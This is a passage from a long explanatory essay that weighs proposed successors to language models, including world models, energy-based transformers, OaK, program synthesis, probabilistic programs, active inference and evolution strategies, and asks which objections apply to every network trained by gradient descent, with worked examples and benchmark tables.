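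Its public case against language models also relies on old comparisons. 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reproduces in Chinese a talk that co-founder Pascale Fung gave at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. Fung called next-token prediction the wrong objective and presented several tests of physical understanding. On one, people scored 64.7%, a Claude model 41.2%, and GPT-4o less than 35.2%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and by late 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored above people on FlowBench's questions about relative position. On IntPhys 2, another of the tests Fung presented, a JEPA beat the general models but scored below people.

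Not every company building world models agrees with LeCun about generation. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model of text, images, video and 3D scenes as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". The term "world model" refers to a system's purpose, not to how it generates output or which architecture it uses.

### Other proposed successors

*Energy-based models* give a whole candidate answer a number, its energy, which is low if the answer is good. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares them with autoregressive models. To turn scores into probabilities, an autoregressive model only has to compare the possible tokens at each position. With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, that takes 10⁸ scores. An energy-based model that judges whole texts would have to compare all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it has to work without exact probabilities. But it never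 has to commit to an early token before judging the rest. Miranda stresses that the choice between the two kinds of model is separate from the choice of architecture, and a transformer can compute the energy.

Gladstone and colleagues built such transformers in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), but for text their model still produces one token at a time. It starts with a random prediction p for the next token and improves it in steps, with the weights fixed:

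p ← p − α ∇ₚE(context, p)

In a toy example where the energy is (p − 3)² and α is 0.25, a prediction that starts at 0 moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.63. The method uses gradient descent both to refine each prediction and to train the weights. The paper reports that its models improved up to 35% faster than standard transformers as training was scaled up. That trend was measured on small models and may not continue at larger sizes, and each training step takes more compute.

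*OaK* goes further from current practice. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), presented it in 2025 as a design for an agent that learns entirely from its own experience, with no human text to imitate, and never stops training. The agent would pick a feature of its experience, such as holding a cup, and make it a goal. It would then learn how to achieve that goal, learn what this behaviour leads to, and use that knowledge to plan.

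Much of the learning in such an agent still follows gradients. In temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's best-known methods, an agent adjusts its estimate of future reward using the reward it receives and its next estimate. Suppose it expects 5, receives a reward of 1, and then expects 6, which it discounts to 5.4. The first estimate was too low by 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4, so the agent moves its weights along that estimate's gradient to raise it. This isn't gradient descent on a fixed error, because the target depends on the same weights. OaK also needs a way to invent and discard features, which need not use gradients. Sutton presented OaK as a design with parts still missing, so nobody can yet compare its performance with a language model's.

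A language model's weights stay fixed after training. To address this, *Nested learning* (Behrouz and colleagues at Google, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In the paper's model, Hope, some parts change with nearly every token and others only after many tokens, so new information can last longer than it would in a running summary. Google reports that Hope, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, predicted text better than standard transformers of similar size. The updates Hope makes during use are themselves a form of gradient descent, and ordinary training sets the starting weights. If Hope succeeds, it will be evidence for letting models keep learning after training, and for using gradients to do so.

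*State-space models* such as Mamba change the least, usually replacing little besides attention. They are about as limited as transformers in tracking state. Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models were worse than the transformer at tasks such as copying from the input. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 percentage points over 12 tasks.

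| Proposal | Main change | Gradient-trained? | Contains a transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | predicts representations of video | yes | yes |
| Energy-based transformer | improves each prediction in steps | yes | yes |
| OaK | learns continually from experience | largely, as designed | not specified |
| Hope | keeps changing its weights during use | yes | not in its main version |
| Mamba | replaces attention | yes | no, but hybrids keep attention |

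### Would a successor be a new paradigm?

On one reading, most of these researchers use gradient-trained deep learning, like the people they criticise, but disagree with them about the training objective. A company that trains language models could build a JEPA, the architecture LeCun proposes, with the same chips, much of the same software and often the same transformer layers. If a JEPA reached general intelligence, it would refute Chollet's objection to curve fitting.

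On the other reading, the optimiser is the wrong basis for deciding whether the replacements differ from today's AI. LeCun's convolutional networks of the late 1980s and today's chatbots both learn by gradient descent, but we can infer little from that about what either can do. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls JEPA a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. V-JEPA 2-AC also searches for actions that will reach a goal shown in a picture, rather than imitating what people did, so it can pursue a new goal as soon as someone supplies a new picture.

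The second reading better explains why LeCun expects such different abilities from the two kinds of system. But it doesn't make JEPA an alternative to deep learning, and much of the disagreement disappears once people say "a new objective" or "a new learning rule" instead of "a new paradigm". How much the objective matters is still an empirical question. Dreamer 4 already makes it hard to answer because it combines the two approaches. A language-model developer could also add a JEPA loss to an existing model, and both approaches would then deserve some credit for its success.

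Some of LeCun's allies are cautious about how much has been proved about JEPA. Jiang quotes Balestriero as saying that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstractions a model has extracted are useful. Jiang also points out that it isn't clear that V-JEPA 2's representations are rich enough for planning in an open environment. LeCun himself describes a world model as a key component of an intelligent system, not the whole of it.

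### What a convincing win would look like

Most published wins for JEPAs are over other vision or robot models. Kuhn and colleagues gave LeVJEPA and rival encoders equal budgets, which makes their result good evidence about how to train an encoder. It can't show that a JEPA is a better route to general intelligence than a language model, because the comparison didn't include a language model.

A fairer test would follow Miranda's proposal to fix the model size, data and computation and compare the two kinds of training. For JEPA, this means giving a token-predicting model the same video and robot recordings. The data and computation used to train any pretrained parts should count too. Miranda suggests building energy-based models out of existing language models, which is sensible for a university lab, but a win by such a model would be due in large part to next-token training. Computation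 during use also matters, since a planner that searches for 16 seconds per action uses much more per decision than a model that answers at once.

Both systems would also need to attempt the same tasks, with current models on each side. One test, predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, comes close to this. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, against 27.6% for PlausiVL, an 8-billion-parameter system that includes a language model. But the systems only had to predict one second ahead, from a fixed list of actions, and PlausiVL dates from 2024.

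The most informative results would come from tasks outside each system's usual domain. A JEPA that could debug software or prove a theorem without a language model attached would be strong evidence that its way of learning is general. A language model that could run a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would be equally strong evidence against LeCun's view. For now, V-JEPA 2 answers questions about videos only when researchers connect it to a language model. The combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a video benchmark, which supports combining the two approaches as much as replacing one with the other.

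## Which objections reach every network trained by gradient descent?

Nearly all the proposed replacements for language models learn by gradient descent, so an objection to gradient descent would apply to them too. Critics have raised five such objections, which don't depend on a network's architecture, its data or the order in which it generates output. They say gradient-trained networks are bad at recombining what they have learned, can't find certain simple rules, can't keep learning, need far more examples than people do, and reach correct answers through badly organised internal workings.

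Each objection could be claiming that networks trained by gradient descent cannot avoid a fault, that avoiding it takes a lot of resources, or that ordinary training usually produces it, though other training might not. A single counterexample would refute the first kind of claim but not the third.

### Can networks recombine what they know?

In 1997 the psychologist Gary Marcus trained small neural networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers as examples. As Marcus (2018) recalls in *Deep Learning*, the networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network output 14, and adding units or layers didn't help.

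Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was always 0 in training. The gradient for a weight on an input is proportional to that input, so training never adjusted the weights on the last digit. "Copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" also fit the even numbers equally well, so learning the second rule produced no error that could have corrected the network. Which rule a network learns depends on its design. A network that applied the same weights to every digit would learn from the other digits how to copy the last one, so the failure is not a limit of gradient descent in general.

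Marcus's test is a simple case of an older argument. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain that a system of symbols has this property, called systematicity, by default, because it builds both sentences from the same parts. A neural network could learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but they objected that the theory of neural networks does not explain why all human minds do. A network that can do any intellectual work a person can would therefore not necessarily answer their challenge.

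*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested how people and a small transformer interpret new combinations of words in invented languages. One word might mean a red circle, and another might mean "repeat the circle before this three times". After studying 14 examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly 80.7% of the time. The transformer, trained on 100,000 exercises with varying rules, scored 82.4%. On a benchmark where "jump" appears only by itself in training and the test uses instructions such as "jump twice", this training cut the error rate from 99.3% to 0.2%. A standard network can therefore learn to use new words systematically. But the model got every answer wrong on benchmark tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than in training.

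Goodale and Mascarenhas found failures on tasks closer to the training exercises. In those exercises, a word could mean repeating a circle two to eight times. The model could not learn a word that meant "repeat nine times", or one that meant "repeat once", which is the same as Marcus's copying task. They also tested 100 random instructions in one of the languages, changing which words stood for which colours. The model got 51 of them right every time and 25 wrong every time. They did not give these tests to people, but they doubt that people would fail them. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also conclude that the method works only in a very narrow setting.

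More varied training seems to help more than extra examples of the same kind. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image networks lost 27% to 95% of their accuracy on feature combinations they had not seen in training. More images of familiar combinations were not enough, but a wider range of features helped. In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), a small transformer trained by Lake and Baroni's method learned to combine movements such as shifts and rotations in new ways, a task on which large language models often fail. Poor recombination is therefore a tendency, but *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes current models as still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

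### Can gradient descent find every simple rule?

Some rules are easy to state but very hard to learn from gradients. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) study one such rule, parity, in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Each input is a list of d bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in a secret subset. The network has to learn from examples to predict the label.

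A network that gets the secret subset almost right does no better than chance. If the subset is bits 1 and 2 and the network multiplies bits 1, 2 and 3, its answer is right only when bit 3 is +1, which is half the time.

The gradient has the same problem. With squared error, the labels pull on each weight by an amount equal to the average, over all inputs, of the label times the weight's effect on the output. Take three bits, and suppose that raising some weight pushes the output up when most of the bits are +1 and down by the same amount when most are −1. The pull then depends on the secret subset as follows:

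| Secret subset | Number of such subsets | Pull on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| no bits | 1 | 0 |
| one bit | 3 | +1/2 |
| two bits | 3 | 0 |
| all three bits | 1 | −1/2 |

The average of the squared pulls is (4 × 1/4) / 8 = 1/8. More bits would mean more subsets, but the squared pulls would still add up to at most 1, so the average would shrink. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a randomly chosen parity, the variance of the gradient between possible targets is at most

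G² / 2ᵈ

where G limits how strongly the output responds to the weights. This holds for any architecture. With 30 bits there are about a billion subsets, and the typical pull is at most about G/33,000. Training estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, and the noise in that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. The batch would need roughly a billion examples before the pull stood out from the noise. In their experiment, a small network did no better than guessing at around 30 bits.

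Intermediate steps make the problem much easier. In an example from *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024), the secret subset is eight bits out of 16, which leaves 12,870 possibilities. If the training examples also show the products of the secret bits taken two at a time, then the products of those products, and so on up to the answer, the network has to learn seven multiplications of two numbers each. For the first, there are only 120 pairs to choose from. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can learn such a chain in a single gradient update if it sees the correct intermediate results during training. This is teacher forcing, which did harm in the path-star task because the correct earlier tokens gave away the later ones, but here the intermediate results supply steps that the network could not have found by itself.

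Even without these steps, some forms of gradient descent can learn parity. The impossibility proofs assume that training uses only approximate gradients, whose errors can hide the signal. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent on small batches can learn parities in a feasible number of steps from carefully chosen starting weights. Gaussian elimination, an ordinary algorithm, can also find the subset from roughly as many examples as there are bits, and a language model could write a program that runs it.

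In practice, this objection is about how much training a network needs. The amount is prohibitive when a partly correct answer scores no better than a guess and nobody can supply the intermediate steps. This is as true in 2026 as it was in 2017. It isn't clear how many important tasks are like this, though most give at least some credit for partial progress.

### Can a network keep learning?

Training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0, and its first task requires their sum to be 2. Gradient descent raises both to 1. The next task requires only that the first weight be 3. Gradient descent raises it to 3 and leaves the second at 1, so the sum is now 4 and the network can no longer do the first task. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but the error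 on the second task contains no information about the first task.

Training on old and new examples together avoids this but requires more storage and computation. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied the problem at Bosch, which introduced 25 product configurations over five years. Factory machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible. Methods designed for continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

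Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. They reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder. In related experiments, many of the networks' units stopped responding to almost any input.

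Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, which resets a few of the least-used units to random values throughout training. In one network, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. The networks kept learning, apparently indefinitely, and the researchers conclude that the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning". They also claim that gradient descent needs a random component to keep learning, but their results only partly support this. On the picture tasks, a penalty on large weights was enough to keep networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks without added randomness.

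*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that changing the function each unit computes restored much of the networks' ability to learn but didn't stop them from forgetting. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep networks with purely linear units keep their ability to learn. Such networks can learn only linear representations, so the finding suggests a trade-off between the ability to keep learning and what a network can represent.

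Ordinary training tends to cause both forgetting and loss of plasticity. Retraining can avoid forgetting, but it takes more computation. It is less clear how much plasticity large language models lose. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic test too expensive, and they note that the loss may not occur when there are only a few tasks. Developers mostly avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed once a model is in use.

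#### Do long contexts and external memory solve the problem?

A model can use new information from its prompt or a stored file without changing its weights, so it doesn't overwrite what it learned in training. This works well for facts, such as a client's address or the state of a project.

Models get less reliable as their prompts get longer. Zhang and colleagues kept the text outside the model and let the model write code that passed short pieces to fresh copies of itself. After training only on short tasks, this system handled tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The same model without this setup improved less on the long tasks.

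Skills are harder to acquire this way. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the documentation for five obscure programming languages and asked them to solve 80 problems in each. The top models solved all 80 in Python, but the best result in any of the obscure languages was nine, even with several attempts and error messages from the interpreter. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The result suggests that reading a manual is a poor substitute for training, although these languages are deliberately awkward and a person who knew only Python would struggle too. Zhang and colleagues also found that training the model inside their system improved its performance on a set of hard tasks by an average of 26.9%.

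External memory therefore answers the objection that a language model can't take in new facts after training, but only partly answers the objection that it can't get better with practice.

### How many examples do networks need compared with people?

A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. LeCun estimates that a typical language model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 15 trillion words, which is nearly 70,000 times as many. The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns about far more subjects and languages than any person. But nobody has trained a model with the general abilities of today's best systems on as little text as a person takes in.

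Comparisons between people and networks on a single task depend on how much earlier learning is counted. Lake and Baroni's participants learned an invented language from 14 examples in about 23 minutes, while the network first needed 100,000 exercises. But during the test the network also worked from a handful of examples, and the participants already had a lifetime of practice with language. A fair comparison would include that practice, and perhaps also the brain structure that evolution provided.

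*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* cites a benchmark on which people with fewer than ten examples learned new visual objects faster than the strongest convolutional networks tested. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* attributes deep learning's need for large amounts of data to weak inductive biases, meaning that a network starts with few expectations about what kind of rule to look for. Training on many related tasks can supply such expectations, as it did for Lake and Baroni's network, but that training also takes data.

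This objection is about the amount of data that training needs, and it still holds for the initial training of current models. How much it matters depends on how much data is available. Developers can get trillions of words of text, but robot demonstrations are scarce, and so are examples of anything new.

### Do networks get the right answers in the wrong way?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked and a program made new ones by randomly changing the networks that drew them. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture, and the two pictures look identical.

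The networks are very different inside. The evolved one represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers, so the same weights shape both sides. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. The trained network shows no symmetry until its last layer, and changing its weights produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network stores one idea in separate pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

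The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so the difference between them can matter only when something changes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues similarly that two networks can match on everything observed but differ in their predictions about what an intervention would cause. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new things and at handling unfamiliar material. A direct test would be to train both networks to draw a second face and see which learns faster.

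The evidence from language models is suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed when asked to do the same with words. These are a few hand-picked examples, but much larger tests, such as *Humanity's First Exam*, still find some inconsistency even in the best models. A fractured representation could cause this inconsistency, but so could poor vision, which accounted for most of the errors.

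Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that draws one picture is a toy example, and that more data might unify the pieces. They also don't think gradient descent is the only cause. When researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to aim for a fixed target picture, the networks came out bloated too. This suggests that training for a fixed goal is a cause, since the people using Picbreeder had no such goal and came across symmetry long before they found the skull.

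Goal-directed training may therefore tend to produce fractured representations, but nobody has shown how common they are in large models. Kumar and colleagues expected the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is sparse. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with a severe version of that prediction, though a milder one could still be true.

### Marcus's list from 2018

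Many of these objections appear in Marcus's 2018 list of ten concerns about deep learning. He worded nine of the ten to describe deep learning "thus far", and wrote that none of them arose from a flaw in the underlying mathematics. Later progress can therefore make an item out of date without showing that he was wrong at the time.

| Concern in 2018 | Does it still stand in late 2026? |
|---|---|
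| Needs a great deal of data | Yes for training, though a trained model can often use a new word after one definition |
| Transfers poorly to changed tasks | Partly: models that solved every problem in Python failed nearly all of them in obscure languages |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Mostly not in practice: models write long, deeply nested proofs and programs |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Much less for text, but people still do far better than the best model on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the test about images and video |
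| Is not transparent | Yes: researchers can read some of what a network represents, but cannot fully explain most answers |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Mostly not: models learn from textbooks and can consult documents |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Partly: Dreamer 4 predicts the results of actions, but ordinary prediction does not separate the two |
| Assumes a stable world | Yes: most models' weights stay fixed after training |
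| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Yes: the best models still answer some easy questions inconsistently |
| Is hard to engineer with | Partly: a checker such as Lean can guarantee a proof, but most tasks have no such checker |

Marcus also predicted that reaching AGI would require adding other techniques to deep learning, which he wanted to keep as "one tool among many". Systems that combine a language model with a proof checker or ordinary software are consistent with that prediction but don't confirm it, because a network might eventually manage without the added tools.

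## What could replace gradient-based learning, and how far has it got?

One alternative to gradient descent is to give up neural networks and learn something else, such as a computer program. Another is to keep the network but train it without backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient, which works backwards from the error at the output through each layer. Only the first would answer Chollet's complaint about curve fitting, because a network trained by a different algorithm would still be a curve with adjustable parameters.

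### Program synthesis

Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits a few examples. If "cat" should become "tac" and "pen" should become "nep", a program that reverses its input fits both, and it will also work on a word of a thousand letters. *MADIL* (2025) cites the success of FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that infers from one or two examples how to reformat a column of text.

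The main difficulty, as Fitzgerald explains in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (2020), is that the number of programs grows exponentially with their size. With 100 possible operations, there are 100ᵏ programs of k steps. A computer that tests a million programs per second could try every five-step program in under three hours, but would need about three million years to try every ten-step program.

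A library of reusable pieces makes the search shorter. Suppose a ten-step program consists of two five-step pieces, and the library already contains each piece as a single operation. The program now has two steps, and with 102 operations to choose from at each step, there are only 102² = 10,404 programs of that length. The search also gets shorter if a guide can narrow each of the original ten steps to five likely operations. That leaves about 9.8 million programs, which take ten seconds to search.

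*DreamCoder* (2020) combines the two. The system first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, then adds code that recurs in the solutions to its library. Finally, it trains a neural network on programs generated at random from the library, so that the network learns to predict which operations a task needs. On text-editing problems, one of eight kinds of task it was applied to, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

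### How program synthesis has done on ARC-AGI

Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules vary between tasks and require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, so knowledge of the world should not help. According to Turing Post, Chollet argued at the time that deep learning is weak at this kind of reasoning, and that a system that writes a small program for each task could adapt to new ones.

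The early contests supported him. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search over handwritten operations, and similar solvers dominated for the next three years. *MADIL* criticises such searches as nearly blind because they use the correct output grid only to score candidate programs, not to suggest the next step.

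Deep learning took the lead in 2024, when test-time training reached 53.5%. This method adjusts a network's weights to each puzzle's examples. The foundation then moved to ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. A team from NVIDIA won in 2025 with 24%, using test-time training on a network with 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 results and that the best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation.

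High scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI may partly reflect training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that developers can generate millions of them for training and check the solutions automatically. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model used ARC-AGI's colours to refer to the numbers in a grid, although the prompt never mentioned the benchmark or the colour code.

#### Programs written by language models

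Many strong systems use a language model to propose the programs. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reviews several. Berman's first system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and revise programs, and scored 53.6% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1. Pang added a growing library like DreamCoder's and reached 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Berman's second system described the rules in English instead of code and scored 79.6% and 29.4%. It also differed from Pang's in other ways, such as Pang's use of a library, so we can't tell from these scores whether code or English works better.

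*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) compares execution-guided program synthesis with test-time fine-tuning and other methods in one experiment. In execution-guided synthesis, a network uses the result of running each partial program to select the next step. This method was better than the others at composing new solutions. The result supports Chollet's preference for programs, but the method still relies on a gradient-trained network.

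Gradient-trained networks can also solve some of these puzzles with very little data. The contest report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes CompressARC, which trains a network from scratch on the single puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20% to 34% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

#### Search without a network

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how far a system can get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, uses an evolutionary search and built-in pattern detectors to look for short programs that explain each task's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Confluence Labs, a start-up whose system has language models write the programs, reports solving 97.9% of the public tasks, about seven times as many, at $11.77 each, more than 300,000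 times the cost.

Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVIDIA's winning network from 2025. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they say is higher than either system scores alone. They do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with short games. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores well only if it uses about as few actions as people do. The best models scored below 1% at launch.

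*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents Schema, software that makes a language model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. Schema replayed games that had gone badly and kept the better score, which inflates the second figure. Even so, the gap is strong evidence that writing and testing programs helped that model.

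A stronger model soon did well without such software. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that in September the model scored 99.9% on games that the foundation does not publish when it could keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 54.8% at the same effort setting when it could carry forward only its own written notes. The model turned each game into compact logical rules and tracked them in its own shorthand. Chollet seems to have been right that program-like descriptions help with unfamiliar problems, but a gradient-trained network can produce them.

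#### Ndea

Chollet's company, Ndea, also plans to keep gradient descent. He founded it after leaving Google, with Mike Knoop, who had started the ARC Prize with him. Ndea describes its first goal as merging deep learning with program synthesis. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* describes a plan much like DreamCoder's, in which deep learning guides the search for programs. Ndea does not appear to have published any results yet. If it succeeds, that will be evidence against relying on deep learning alone, but not against using gradient-trained networks as a component.

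### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so it can generate many different examples of the same kind of thing. To learn, a system works backwards from the data to the programs that could have produced it, using Bayes' rule:

P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

The last factor usually favours simple programs. Suppose someone draws three numbers between 1 and 100 at random from a secret set, and they are 16, 8 and 64. One hypothesis is a program that picks any of the 50 even numbers, and another is one that picks any of the six powers of two from 2 to 64. The data are (50/6)³ ≈ 579 times as probable under the second. Even someone who thought "even numbers" ten times as likely beforehand should now favour "powers of two" by about 58 to 1. Three examples are enough because the two hypotheses give these numbers such different probabilities.

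Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied this idea to handwriting in 2015. Their model treats a character as a program for drawing it. The program chooses a number of strokes, builds each from smaller movements and joins them. The model first learned from 30 alphabets which strokes and joins are common. In the test, it was given one example of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 that another person had drawn. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network in the study. When the model drew its own versions of a new character, human judges could barely tell them from people's drawings.

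The experiment shows that a system without a neural network can learn a new concept from one example. But the researchers built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes. The model's training data also included recordings of the pen's movements, while the neural networks saw only images. Later networks reached similar error rates, mostly by training on more characters. Nobody has an equally good description of, say, legal arguments, so it is unclear how far the method extends.

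Recent work often uses a language model to write the programs. In 2023, Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed using a language model to translate a question into a probabilistic program, and Bayesian inference to work out the answer. *OPINE-World* (2026) learns programs as world models for ARC-AGI-3 and cites later work by Tenenbaum and colleagues on synthesising world models for planning.

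Vikash Mansinghka, who develops probabilistic programming languages at MIT, has used Bayesian methods to control what language models write. In a 2025 study, João Loula, Mansinghka and colleagues kept several partial answers at once, weighted each by how well it met the requirements, and dropped the unpromising ones. This let small language models outperform models more than eight times their size on tasks such as writing database queries. The inference step uses no gradients, but it relies on language models that were trained with them.

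### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An active-inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G, which in a common form is

G = −(expected utility + expected information gain)

added up over the steps of the plan. Utility measures how well the predicted outcomes match what the agent prefers. Information gain measures how much the agent expects to learn. Suppose a safe plan has a utility of −1.0 and an information gain of 0.1, while an unfamiliar plan has −1.2 and 0.5. Their values of G are 0.9 and 0.7, so the agent tries the unfamiliar plan. Once it has learned what that plan does, the information gain falls to 0.1 and G rises to 1.1, so the agent goes back to the safe plan.

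This formula is a rule for choosing actions and doesn't specify how an agent learns, and researchers have also built active-inference agents out of ordinary neural networks. *AXIOM* (2025), from the company Verses, describes an agent that uses neither neural networks nor gradients. AXIOM learns to play video games with mixture models, which represent data as a set of clusters. One mixture model groups pixels into objects, and others sort the objects into types, describe how they move and predict what happens when they meet. AXIOM makes each update to these models by direct Bayesian calculation. It adds a new cluster when an observation fits none of the existing ones, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant clusters.

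The developers compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep-learning agents known for learning from little experience. Every agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten simple games. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
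| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM clearly beat BBF and DreamerV3 on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. It had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. According to the paper's text, AXIOM matched or beat both on every game, but by the paper's own figures it was behind both on Cross and Drive.

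The results give little support to active inference itself. When AXIOM chose its actions by expected reward alone, without the information gain, its average rose on eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. AXIOM's advantage over deep learning therefore seems to come mainly from the way it represents objects.

The games also suit AXIOM unusually well. Its developers created them for this study, with single-colour objects that move along smooth paths, and they acknowledge that they built assumptions about such objects into the agent by hand. With more training, BBF and DreamerV3 improved on the games they had failed to learn. AXIOM's developers leave Atari games and Minecraft, which DreamerV3's successor can already play, for future work.

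### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies keep the neural network and do without backpropagation. The training program makes many copies of the network, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and scores every copy on the task. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the direction of the move as

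∇J(μ) = (1/σ) × E[v × f(μ + σv)]

μ is the current list of weights, v is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, σ sets the size of the changes, and f is the score. E is the average over many random choices of v. J is a smoothed version of the score, the average score of all the networks around μ.

Suppose a single weight x has the score f(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. If the weight is 0 and the two random changes are +1 and −1, the scores are −4 and −16. With σ = 1, the formula gives (1 × −4 + (−1) × −16)/2 = 6. The ordinary gradient at 0 is also 6, but the formula needed only the two scores.

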